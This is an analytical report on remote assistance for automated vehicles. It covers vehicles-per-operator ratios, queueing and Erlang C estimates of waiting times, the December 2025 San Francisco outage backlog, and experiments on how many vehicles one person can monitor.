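Bogg and Birrell explain this with two psychological tendencies: the Zeigarnik effect, in which an unfinished task holds a person's attention, and action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. A stopped vehicle triggers both. The amber border eased the tension because it suggested that the vehicle had detected the stop and was handling it. This prevented needless calls at passenger stops, but it also made people less likely to help a vehicle that was really stuck.

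A simpler explanation is that participants called for help because they had good reason to suspect a fault, rather than because of a bias. When the researchers withheld the alert, the border presumably stayed green, which participants had learned to read as "not stopped", but the video and the timer both showed that the vehicle was stationary. A trial with no border could distinguish between the two explanations.

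The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each participant saw only four stops without the alert, two of each kind, always at the end of a vehicle's video. The participants were not working operators, and they faced no penalty for making an unnecessary call.

They also did not have to decide whether a vehicle could go. Calling a colleague unnecessarily wastes some of the colleague's time, but telling a car to go when it should wait can send it past children. The study makes it plausible that long waits also lead operators to release vehicles too early, but nobody has tested that. An operator who fears a collision could just as well keep the car waiting.

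### Better stops and safer restarts

A company can make stops less dangerous by marking on the map where its vehicles should not stop, such as slip roads, level crossings and fire-station exits. An ADS waiting for a remote operator's answer can then stop before these places or continue to a safer one beyond. This works when the vehicle detects a problem well ahead, such as a confusing sign, but not when its sensors suddenly fail. After a collision, driving on to a safer place can be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise car tried to do so.

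Explaining the stop should reduce unnecessary interventions. In the Coventry experiment, the text message influenced participants more than anything else on the screen. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. They suggested adding a view of the cabin or regular updates on passengers, either of which would let an operator see that a long stop is still going as planned.

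Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when there is uncertainty. But silence is a poor warning, because an operator with nine vehicles may not notice a missing message, and a broken connection would look the same. Since participants nearly always responded to explicit requests, a message such as “stopped, cause unknown” seems safer.

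A vehicle's explanation of an event can only be as accurate as its perception of that event. The Cruise car's software would have reported a side impact, and an operator who trusted that report would have had no reason to look for a person under the wheels. Explanations therefore need a separate check against the video before the vehicle moves.

After a collision, Koopman would not let the vehicle move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. For an ordinary stop, the operator could confirm what caused it, whether the cause has gone, who is close to the vehicle and whether the picture is up to date. After any impact, the check has to come before the first movement. The EU rule that a vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after such a confirmation would not obviously have held back the Cruise car, which was still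 on its way to that condition.

Every check also lengthens the stop. On the slip road to US 101, about two more drivers would have gone round the car during a one-minute check. Companies could keep the full procedure for collisions, school buses and other scenes where a wrong “go” could injure someone, and use a shorter one for a parked van. Even a short check requires a free operator, so the stopped car stays in the lane while the operator is busy with another vehicle.

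## What the vehicles-per-operator ratio measures

Companies and reporters usually describe staffing with a single ratio, such as 40 vehicles per operator. Staffing affects how soon an operator is free to help a stopped car, but readers cannot predict the wait from the ratio alone, because 40 vehicles might send an operator four requests an hour or eighty.

### Three numbers behind one ratio

People use “vehicles per operator” for three different quantities:

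- Vehicles per operator on duty is the ratio in the strict sense, and it mostly determines what the service costs to staff.
- Vehicles watched at once is the number that one person has to keep in view, and it determines how thinly that person spreads their attention.
- Requests handled per hour is the number of times an operator has to deal with a vehicle's problem. Together with the time each request takes, it determines how busy they are.

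Eiheiji's operator had to watch all three carts constantly, so the vehicles-per-operator ratio matched the number of vehicles the operator watched. Waymo's agents do not monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, according to the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. Software assigns each request to a free agent, who answers it and then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another car. Because no car is assigned to a particular agent, the ratio describes the whole pool rather than any one person's job.

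A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time, so if a company has two lorries per remote driver, one must be parked while the other is being driven.

### What companies have reported

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that as of 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo treats the ratio itself as confidential and declined to give it at a San Francisco hearing two weeks later, according to a summary by SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority.

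The figure of 43 probably overstates how many active cars each agent covers, because the fleet includes cars that are charging or parked at a depot. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) gives average speeds of 22 km/h on San Francisco's main roads and 45 km/h for all US driving. At those speeds, between about 850 and 1,750 Waymo cars would be moving at any moment, which is 12 to 25 per agent. The number of active cars per agent would be higher if it included cars waiting for a passenger, and it would also be higher during the evening peak.

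The number of vehicles per operator is lower when all staff are counted, not only those on duty. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but Waymo's own figure counts agents on duty. Staffing one position around the clock takes at least four people each working 40 hours a week, so Waymo probably needs about 300 agents, or one for every ten cars.

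The figures for two Chinese robotaxi companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, are less direct. The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen (2026) took them from a newsletter whose writer had listened to the companies' earnings calls.

| Company | Period | Vehicles per operator | Operators' work | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | Answering requests from a shared pool, including emergencies | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty |
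| WeRide, overall | 2025 | 40, up from 10 a year earlier | Advising cars and talking to passengers | Company statement, reported second-hand |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | Early 2026 | 3 | As above | As above |
| Pony.ai | Early 2026 | 20 | Not described | As above |

Elektroniktidningen describes the ratio as the number of vehicles each operator monitors, which does not match Waymo's account of the job. The article also does not say whether WeRide counts only operators on duty.

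The publication treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is, while acknowledging that the companies drive in different places. Location can make a large difference. WeRide's overall ratio is 13 times its Saudi one, although the same company develops the cars. The ratio may be lower where a new service produces more requests or where local authorities want closer supervision. A small fleet also keeps the ratio low, however good the software is. If a city has three cars and one operator on duty, the ratio is 3 to 1.

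### From a ratio to a workload

An operator's utilisation is the share of their time that requests take up. It depends on three numbers multiplied together:

utilisation = vehicles per operator × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

The table applies this to an operator who always has 40 vehicles.

| Each vehicle requests help | Average handling time | Requests per hour | Utilisation |
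|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 hours | 60 s | 4 | 7% |
| Every 2 hours | 60 s | 20 | 33% |
| Every 30 minutes | 15 s | 80 | 33% |
| Every 2 hours | 3 min | 20 | 100% |
| Every 30 minutes | 60 s | 80 | 133%, which is impossible |

The request rate for real services is missing because the companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) withheld it. Without that rate, a high ratio is weak evidence that cars rarely need help. Waymo provides over 400,000 paid rides a week. If every ride produced one 30-second request, each of the 70 agents would handle about 34 requests an hour and be busy 28 per cent of the time. A ratio of 43 is therefore compatible with anything from almost no requests to one on every trip.

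A company could publish the number of requests its cars send or the number its staff answer, and the first might be many times the second. Waymo's letter says that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. Such a request takes none of an agent's time if it is resolved while still in the queue, but it does take time if an agent has already opened the view and begun to read the scene.

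Handling time can change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. These are shares, so they do not show how far the total number of interactions fell. If software takes over the easy cases first, the remaining requests may take longer to resolve, in which case the workload will fall proportionally less than the number of requests.

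A company can also reduce handling time by asking staff to work faster. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Cutting the average handling time from 60 seconds to 30 halves utilisation without hiring anyone, but agents may give more wrong answers.

### One operator and 40 vehicles

Even at one-third utilisation, some vehicles will have to wait for the operator. Suppose one operator covers 40 vehicles, and each sends a request every two hours on average, at random and independently of the others. Requests take an average of 60 seconds to handle, with many short ones and a few long ones, and the operator deals with them in order of arrival.

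Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait for this case. If λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, μ is the number the operator could handle per hour and ρ is the utilisation, λ/μ, then:

average wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here λ is 20 and μ is 60, so ρ is one-third. The average wait is one-third divided by 40, which is 1/120 of an hour, or 30 seconds. Two-thirds of requests arrive when the operator is free and do not wait. The other third wait 90 seconds on average.

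| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Share waiting over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 s | 9% |
| 40 | 67% | 2 min | 34% |
| 54 | 90% | 9 min | 74% |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | Rises towards 100% |

Doubling the requests quadruples the wait. Tripling them to 60 one-minute requests an hour leaves the operator no spare time. In theory, one person can handle exactly that many, but the operator cannot work ahead. If no request comes for three minutes, those minutes are lost, and the three extra requests that arrive later join a queue that never fully clears. In a real fleet of 40, the queue would eventually level off because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then several cars would usually be standing still.

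Longer requests increase waiting times more than more frequent ones do. If the number of requests stays at 20 an hour but each takes two minutes, utilisation is again 67 per cent, yet the average wait is four minutes instead of two. Cars then have to wait for an operator who is busier and takes longer over each request.

A few very long requests also lengthen waits more than many medium ones do. Suppose 19 out of 20 requests take 30 seconds and the twentieth, perhaps a collision, takes ten and a half minutes. The average request still takes 60 seconds and utilisation is still one-third, but the average wait rises from 30 seconds to 86 because every car that calls during the long request has to wait for it to finish. This is a practical reason for Waymo to have a separate team for collisions and emergency responders, in addition to the skill such scenes require.

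### Ten operators and 400 vehicles

Ten operators who share the requests of 400 vehicles have the same ratio of 40 to 1 and the same utilisation of one-third. But a car now waits only if all ten are busy when it calls. The Erlang C formula, which many call centres use for staffing, gives the chance of this as about 0.25 per cent.

| Operators | Vehicles | Share that wait | Average wait | Share that wait if requests double | Average wait if requests double |
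|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 30 s | 67% | 120 s |
| 2 | 80 | 17% | 7.5 s | 53% | 48 s |
| 5 | 200 | 3% | 0.5 s | 33% | 12 s |
| 10 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.02 s | 17% | 3 s |

Pooling works because a busy spell for some vehicles usually coincides with a quiet one for others. For the same reason, at a ratio of 40 to 1, a fleet of thousands provides a much better service than a town with one operator.

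The pool of agents who can answer a request can be smaller than the company's total number of agents. Waymo's software assigns a request only to an agent certified for that type. If half of a ten-person team can answer only one type and the other half only another, and requests divide equally between the two types, the company has two pools of five. About 3 per cent of requests would then have to wait, 12 times as many as with a single pool of ten.

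Pooling also tempts a company to raise the ratio. The ten operators could cover about 1,050 vehicles, or 105 each, with the same 30-second average wait that one operator achieves with 40. But they would be busy 88 per cent of the time, and a 14 per cent rise in requests would leave them no spare time, whereas the lone operator could absorb a rise of nearly 200 per cent. On an ordinary day, passengers would not see this difference in their average waits.

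### When every vehicle calls at once

The calculations so far assume that vehicles call independently of one another. If all 400 call in the same minute, ten operators who take 60 seconds per request need 40 minutes to handle them all. A single operator whose 40 vehicles all call at once also needs 40 minutes, so pooling gives no advantage when every vehicle calls at the same time.

Sharing operators across cities still helps when a problem affects only one city. If the ten operators serve ten cities with 40 vehicles each and only one city loses power, they can clear its 40 requests in about four minutes, plus any time they spend on requests from the other nine.

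A power cut in San Francisco tested this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left nearly a third of the city without electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a “concentrated spike” in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

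Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars coped in the early stages of the power outage but had trouble as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. KQED reported that each lasted two minutes or more, so cars were stopped for a combined total of at least 53 hours. SFCTA wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the outage zone between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA's figure therefore seems to count stoppages, which averaged about two per car.

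The day's total does not look overwhelming. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, each of 70 agents would have had 100 minutes of work, or 28 per cent of their time if all the requests had come between 5 pm and 11 pm. Waymo may have had fewer agents on duty in December than in February, and they were also serving other cities, but the average load still explains little. The timing of the requests probably explains more. If all 800 cars had requested help at once, 70 agents taking a minute per request would have needed over 11 minutes to answer them all, and a car that had been helped could have needed help again at the next dark junction.

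Agents may also have taken longer than usual to answer, because they had to judge unlit junctions full of impatient drivers, sometimes with a police officer directing traffic by hand.

Two features of the outage made the backlog harder to clear. On an ordinary day, the ADS resolves most requests on its own, so a long queue partly clears without agents. At the dark signals, the cars stood still until an agent replied, adding to the traffic that was blocking others. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so agents might have had to release particular cars first. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may approve a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is further down the queue.

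At the same time, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more that emergency crews moved. Drivers on the spot are much scarcer than remote agents, so each car that nobody could release remotely probably blocked the street for far longer.

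Fortune (2025) quoted the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who thought the cars' software had not failed and called the episode an “operational management failure”. The queueing arithmetic supports his view. A rule that makes cars request confirmation at dark signals adds little work for operators when one signal fails, but it produces hundreds of requests with a single cause when hundreds of signals fail together. The company could have foreseen that.

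Waymo first tried to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively. This is the only remedy that works as fast as the surge in requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are behaving unpredictably. The net effect on safety depends on how often agents had been correcting the cars, which Waymo has not published.

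Adding staff is slower. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand and can add agents accordingly, but another Waymo manager could not tell them how many people the company had added for surges. Jain also argued that having agents in the Philippines had made no difference during the outage. He was probably right about the length of the queue, because an extra tenth of a second of network delay is tiny compared with minutes of waiting.

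The remaining option is to take vehicles off the road before the queue grows too long. Waymo at first let passengers finish their trips, then eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks its operators' utilisation in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Offering fewer rides lowers the vehicles-per-operator ratio within minutes, provided the cars can still reach somewhere to park.

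Unanswered requests matter less if the vehicle has a safe alternative. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, requires that a missing reply not affect safety, and says a lorry would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway (Aurora, 2026). A lorry can do that at most motorway exits, but a robotaxi in the middle of a gridlocked junction often has nowhere to go.

### Staffing the whole of the United States

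Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, applied the Erlang C formula to the whole United States, assuming that every road vehicle was automated and that any operator could help any vehicle. He used traffic surveys to estimate that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

No company had published a request rate, so Goodall used disengagements instead. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automation fails or its safety driver takes over, and California required companies to report them. He also had no data on handling times, so he tried one, five and ten minutes. The table gives the total workforce, including people on their days off.

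| Average time between requests per vehicle | 1 min each | 5 min each | 10 min each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 44 hours (Waymo's disengagement rate in 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 397 hours (Waymo's disengagement rate in 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |

Under his strict safety target, a vehicle could need help when no operator was free no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated at the wheel, a rate he estimated from the medical records of airline pilots. The target had little effect on the number of operators needed. With five-minute requests every 397 hours, tightening it from one failure in a hundred hours to one in a billion required only 6.3 per cent more operators. The number depended almost entirely on the request rate and the handling time.

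In that scenario, roughly 5,600 operators would be on duty during the day, each covering about 4,500 moving vehicles. Waymo's actual figure in 2026 was between 12 and 25. Goodall's far larger pool explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the disengagement rate. He warned that vehicles might request help more often than test drivers had taken over. Waymo's cars do request help for reasons that would not count as disengagements. They may ask for more context even when they could proceed confidently, and some requests are only to check whether the cabin is clean.

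Operators in a pool this large would be busy about 95 per cent of the time at the peak. Goodall tested how they would cope with an emergency by adding a million vehicles, to simulate people fleeing a terrorist attack. At the night-time peak, this raised traffic by less than 6 per cent, but 57 per cent of requests had to wait, for 8 seconds on average. During the day, 16 per cent had to wait, for less than a second.

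These reassuring waits depend on each extra vehicle asking for help at the usual rate of once every 397 hours. In San Francisco, the power cut made the same cars call far more often, so the number of cars hardly mattered. If 100,000 of Goodall's vehicles called at once with five-minute problems, the 5,600 day-shift operators would need an hour and a half to handle them, even if they took no calls from the rest of the country.

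### When the operator drives the whole trip

Ratios are much lower when remote operators do all the driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) models lorries in the Dutch province of South Holland. A remote operator drove each lorry from departure to arrival, took a break, and then took over the next lorry in the queue while the first loaded or unloaded. The model used 1 per cent of the region's simulated delivery tours, allowed up to three minutes for each takeover, and required operators to rest for 45 minutes after at most four and a half hours of driving.

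Staffing here is measured in operators per vehicle, the inverse of the usual ratio. With a nine-hour working day, 0.6 operators per vehicle, or about 1.7 vehicles per operator, was enough to complete every tour with almost no delay. Delays grew quickly as the ratio fell below 0.6.

| Operators per vehicle | Vehicles per operator | Result over a nine-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | All tours completed, almost no delay |
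| 0.5 | 2 | More than 90% of tours completed on time; total time 5–10% longer |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Lorries that queued waited 85 minutes on average; total time 86% longer |

The utilisation formula explains most of this threshold. An average tour lasted 7.4 hours, and the lorry was on the road for 3.7 of them. Each lorry therefore needed a driver half the time, so 0.5 operators per vehicle would be just enough if departures never coincided and nobody needed a break. The extra 0.1 covers rest, takeovers and the busy morning hours.

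When the remote driving centre stayed open for 24 hours, 0.3 operators per vehicle became workable. Lorries waited an average of only 4 to 12 minutes for an operator, whereas the same ratio produced waits of over an hour in the other scenario. Departures were more spread out in the 24-hour scenario, and the 800 vehicles in the ratio included all those that drove at some point in the day, whether or not they were on the road at the same time.

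The simulation covers only driving. Madadi and colleagues calculate a saving of 40 per cent of driver labour at 0.6 operators per vehicle, but they leave out the wages of whoever would take over lorry drivers' work at the loading dock. They also leave out the cost of vehicles and late deliveries. A company that uses remote driving only when an ADS gets stuck could have far more vehicles per operator, because each session might last a few minutes, while an average trip takes nearly an hour.

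In Goodall's model and the lorry simulation, operators also work equally well however many vehicles they serve, and switching from one unfamiliar street to another doesn't make them slower or more prone to error. If each switch added 15 seconds to a one-minute request, the lone operator with 40 vehicles would be busy 42 per cent of the time instead of 33, and the average wait would rise from 30 seconds to 54.

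## How attention holds up across several vehicles

Real operators, unlike those in queueing models, have limited attention, and how much the vehicles compete for it depends on the job. Looking after several vehicles can involve four demands:

- Watching: scanning all the vehicles for signs of trouble.
- Choosing: deciding which vehicles need help, and which needs it first.
- Switching: leaving one vehicle's situation and understanding another's.
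- Keeping watch: noticing trouble elsewhere while helping one vehicle.

During the Level 2 service at Eiheiji, the operator mainly had to watch three carts and choose when to step in. A Waymo agent mainly switches between cars, because the cars send requests for help automatically and software assigns them. An operator who works alone and drives any vehicle that gets stuck also has to watch the fleet, choose when to step in and switch between vehicles.

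Researchers' estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell attribute much of this range to experiments that combined monitoring with direct interaction, which made the estimates depend on how long and complicated the interaction was. They therefore tested monitoring alone.

### Three, five, seven and nine vehicles

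In the Coventry experiment, participants intervened more often when a stopped vehicle gave no amber alert, but the experiment's main purpose was to find the best fleet size. The 24 participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring. Each completed four 15-minute trials, one per fleet size, in varying order.

The videos of the vehicles ran side by side on a single 50-inch screen. Once participants had passed a stuck vehicle to the imaginary second operator, they did nothing more with it. According to Bogg and Birrell, each vehicle presented a situation meant to prompt a call to the second operator about once every ten minutes. The gaps in the table follow from that rate.

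| Vehicles | Average gap between situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 min 20 s | Needless interventions |
| 5 | 2 min | Highest situation awareness; monitoring in its best range |
| 7 | 1 min 26 s | Monitoring still in its best range |
| 9 | 1 min 7 s | Manageable for a short time |

The result for nine vehicles is less certain than the rest. Bogg and Birrell report that participants could cope with temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both accounts could be accurate if average scores fell but varied too much between people for the fall to be statistically significant. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small decline, so it would be unwise to rely on operators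 being able to handle surges to nine safely.

Some of the difficulty with nine vehicles may also have come from small pictures, which a larger display would fix. Bogg and Birrell divided the screen into equal sections, so each picture shrank as the fleet grew.

Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. The amber border appeared after a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, so some participants may have been waiting for it. Thirteen seconds is a short delay for a vehicle that has already stopped, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 180 metres in that time.

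The university concluded that one person can "safely" monitor up to five vehicles. The experiment measured how well people noticed and judged stops, but it used recordings of vehicles, so a mistake could not cause a crash.

The study also cannot show how many vehicles one person can monitor while also solving the problems that arise. Five vehicles produced about 30 problems an hour. If each took a minute to solve, calls from one monitor would have filled half of the second operator's time, and calls from two monitors would have filled all of it. Ten vehicles would then need at least three people, or about 3.3 vehicles per person. If the monitors had handled the calls themselves, they would have spent half their time looking at a single vehicle.

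### Too little to do

With three vehicles, participants tended to micromanage, often misjudging ordinary situations as needing help and passing vehicles on unnecessarily. Participants became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, and someone watching three vehicles has more time to study a whole stop at a junction than someone watching nine.

The university's explanation is that the task was too easy and made people over-alert. The trial itself may have contributed, since volunteers who come to a laboratory to find stuck vehicles probably expect to find some. An employee five hours into a quiet shift might instead stop paying attention. Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, says in NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026) that monitoring becomes boring when vehicles rarely need help, and that bored operators miss things.

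Too little work could therefore lead operators to intervene too often or too rarely. The Coventry trials could show the first problem but were probably too short to show the second.

Feng and her colleagues propose giving operators more information about each vehicle and having them follow it more closely, so that they can see trouble coming before the vehicle requests help. This would fill the quiet periods and might let operators know what led up to a problem before they step in. It would also limit how many vehicles each operator could cover, because the operator would have to watch all of them. The researchers have not yet tested the idea.

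### Why two studies disagree about four vehicles

Monitoring two vehicles instead of one appears manageable. Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, found that people detected automation failures about as accurately with two simulated vehicles as with one, but reported a higher workload. Participants probably kept up their accuracy by trying harder, which would leave them with less spare capacity. A company that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

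Feng says that people monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. That seems to contradict the Coventry finding that five to seven is best. The difference may be due to how long the signs of trouble last. In Coventry, situations that called for help lasted 51 seconds on average, and a timer, a coloured border and a text message all drew attention to them. Other failures, such as a car drifting towards a cyclist, may be visible for only a few seconds.

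Suppose an operator looks at each vehicle's picture for two seconds in turn and notices nothing in the others. A full round takes 4 seconds with two vehicles, 10 with five and 18 with nine. The operator would always see a 51-second stop at any of these fleet sizes. They would always catch a five-second event with two vehicles, but only 70 per cent of the time with five and 39 per cent with nine. People notice some movement in their peripheral vision, so the true figures would be higher, but brief events would still limit the number of vehicles one operator could watch far more than long stops would.

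### Driving one vehicle while watching the rest

In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when an operator has to keep watch while driving. They built a replica of a workstation that Valeo, a car-parts supplier, uses to operate four vehicles at once. It had four wall screens for maps, vehicle data and camera pictures, and a curved screen with a steering wheel and pedals for driving.

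Sixteen people with driving licences but no training as operators took part in 15-minute sessions. Alerts appeared on the wall one at a time, every 20 to 30 seconds, and stayed visible for five seconds. Half of them required a response. For example, participants had to say "map" when there was heavy traffic on a vehicle's route, but not when the traffic was elsewhere. A nearly empty battery and a frozen camera picture also required a response. Participants only monitored in some sessions, and in others they also drove a simulated car along a set route with obstacles.

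| Measure | Monitoring only | Monitoring while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts missed | 25% | 51.7% |
| Reaction time when they responded | 3.27 s | 3.46 s |
| Task load, out of 100 | 46.8 | 58.2 |

Kalamkar and colleagues describe the miss rate as 26.7% higher when people also drove, meaning a difference of 26.7 percentage points. The number of missed alerts slightly more than doubled, from between four and five of the 18 relevant alerts to more than nine. The 24% increase in task load that they report is a relative increase.

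The miss rates in the table are also averages across two versions of the workstation, a physical one and a virtual-reality copy, where people missed more. Judging from the published averages, participants at the physical workstation missed about 21 per cent when monitoring and 48 per cent when also driving.

The paper's introduction also mentions reaction times about a quarter longer, but the measured difference was only 0.19 seconds, or 6 per cent, and was not statistically significant. Driving seems mainly to have kept people from noticing alerts. One participant looked for them only when waiting at red lights. Slow reactions could also have contributed to the missed alerts, because the researchers counted any alert not answered within seven seconds as missed.

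Operators in a real control room could do better than this. The researchers used silent visual alerts to represent events that software cannot detect. When software can detect an event, a spoken alarm would be harder to miss. Participants also drove for the whole 15 minutes, while freeing a stuck vehicle may take only two or three. But the simulated roads had no other traffic or pedestrians, and the video had almost no delay, so the driving was easier than it would be in a city.

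In a second experiment, in which participants only monitored, a layout that fitted everything onto one large screen cut reaction times by about a tenth but did not significantly change how many alerts people missed. Kalamkar and colleagues advise against having one person monitor and drive at the same time. They are more open to operators alternating between the two during a shift, which would also relieve the boredom that five of the sixteen participants reported while monitoring.

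### Four requests in two minutes

Remote assistance takes less continuous attention than driving, so an operator may be able to help several vehicles in quick succession. Colley and colleagues tested this with automated cars approaching roadworks on a three-lane road. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and each participant had two minutes to get them all through. The participant could view two cars at once but guide only one.

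The 23 participants used three ways of guiding a car. The table shows the minimum number of inputs needed per car if the operator doesn't zoom out, and how often an operator with four cars would have to make an input.

| Method | What the operator does | Inputs per car | With four cars, one input every | Workload, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Picks one of the paths the software offers | 3 | 10 s | 6.1 |
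| Waypoint guidance | Clicks points for the software to join up | 7 | 4.3 s | 8.0 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws a path by dragging the mouse | 10 | 3 s | 9.7 |

Participants left more requests unresolved as the number of cars grew, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw the paths. The number of inputs probably explains much of this. Drawing a path is manageable for one car, but with four cars the operator has almost no time to look at the road between inputs.

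Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The cars also strayed further from the middle of their lanes, with an average deviation per car 17 per cent higher with two cars than with one. Colley and colleagues report no significant further increase with three or four, so the loss of precision seems to have come mainly from dividing attention at all. Lane position is only a rough measure of safety, though, particularly in roadworks, where the right path may cross the markings.

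Colley and colleagues suggest one to three simultaneous requests as an appropriate range and favour two, partly because they believe satisfaction was highest with two. However, lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and the average was −0.86 with one request and 0.47 with two, so people were less satisfied with two. The higher workload and greater lane deviation are also reasons to prefer one request at a time. The experiment still shows that untrained people can handle two or three, with some loss of quality.

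The experiment also shows that the vehicle's software affects how many requests a person can manage. If the ADS can offer good paths, the operator can choose one quickly. But the experiment always offered at least one correct path. On a real street, a car may have requested help because its software could not find one, and an operator with three other cars waiting might pick the least bad option without noticing that all of them are wrong.

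### What a switch costs

The switching cost is the time and accuracy an operator loses when their attention moves from one vehicle to another and they have to work out what is happening in the new scene. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Scholtz examined whether one person could control several robots, and treated the time needed to acquire situation awareness separately from the intervention itself.

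Robotics researchers have a simple formula to which this time can be added. As *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, explains, they estimate the largest number of machines one person can control, the "fan-out", from activity time and interaction time. Activity time is how long a machine works usefully for each instruction it receives, and interaction time is how long the person spends giving that instruction:

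fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If each car needs 60 seconds of help every two hours, one operator can handle at most 120 cars, a number called the fan-out. At that limit, the operator would never have a free moment. If understanding each new scene takes another 15 seconds, each interaction takes 75 seconds and the fan-out falls to 96.

Switching time matters more when requests are short. A car that needs 15 seconds of help every half-hour also has a fan-out of 120, but the same switching time halves it to 60. For one operator with 40 such cars, the average wait would rise from 7.5 seconds to a minute. For the 60-second requests that come every two hours, it would rise only from 30 seconds to 54. Making requests quicker to answer therefore helps less than a company might expect, because the operator still has to understand each scene.

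The order of work also affects the number of switches. Suppose two cars each need three instructions. An operator who finishes with one car before turning to the other switches only once, but the second car has to wait. Alternating after every instruction keeps both cars moving but takes five switches. Alternating makes sense only if each car drives for longer than the operator needs to understand the other car's scene.

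Operators may also be unsure when they can hand control back to the automation. Colley and colleagues describe a project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated lorries and had to help during five events, driving in two of them. Participants complained that they had to take control without enough information and did not know when the lorry could take over again. An operator who is unsure whether a vehicle has resumed driving itself will probably keep checking it, which takes attention away from the next vehicle.

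Errors after an operator switches vehicles are harder to estimate than delays. An operator who has just told several cars to pass parked vans may be quicker to assume that the next stationary vehicle is also parked. No experiment described here tests this effect separately. The lorry driver in the Newcastle trial took about four seconds longer to decide when he had been reading, but he was returning to a lorry he already knew, not switching to a different vehicle.

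Giving each operator vehicles in the same area makes switching between them easier, because the streets, weather and local rules stay the same. In *NAVI*, a research poster from Iowa State University, Chen, Korver and Phillips (2025) list this among the arrangements they want to test, along with specialising by type of task and changing the time between tasks. Feng warns that if an operator's two vehicles are close together, a single event, such as another driver behaving erratically, can affect both at once. Assigning vehicles by district therefore makes simultaneous emergencies more likely, though a company could reduce that risk by letting colleagues who know the district share its requests.

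### Who watches the others

When one vehicle takes an operator's whole attention, someone else may have to watch the operator's other vehicles. In a 2022 paper that Colley and colleagues quote, Naohisa Hashimoto and colleagues asked how many additional operators, up to N − 1, a service needs when an operator with N carts takes over one of them.

The upper limit applies only if every remaining cart needs its own person. If the carts can stop safely and wait, as the Level 4 carts at Eiheiji were supposed to, the service may need no extra staff. Most of the difficulty lies between these extremes, where one person can watch several vehicles but someone must watch them constantly.

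Suppose three people each monitor five vehicles, and one person starts driving a stuck vehicle. If the two colleagues each take two of that person's other four vehicles, both have seven, which is still within Coventry's best range. With only two people in the room, the remaining colleague would have nine. A larger room can therefore handle one takeover without extra staff, but if two of the three people are driving at once, the third has 13 vehicles to watch.

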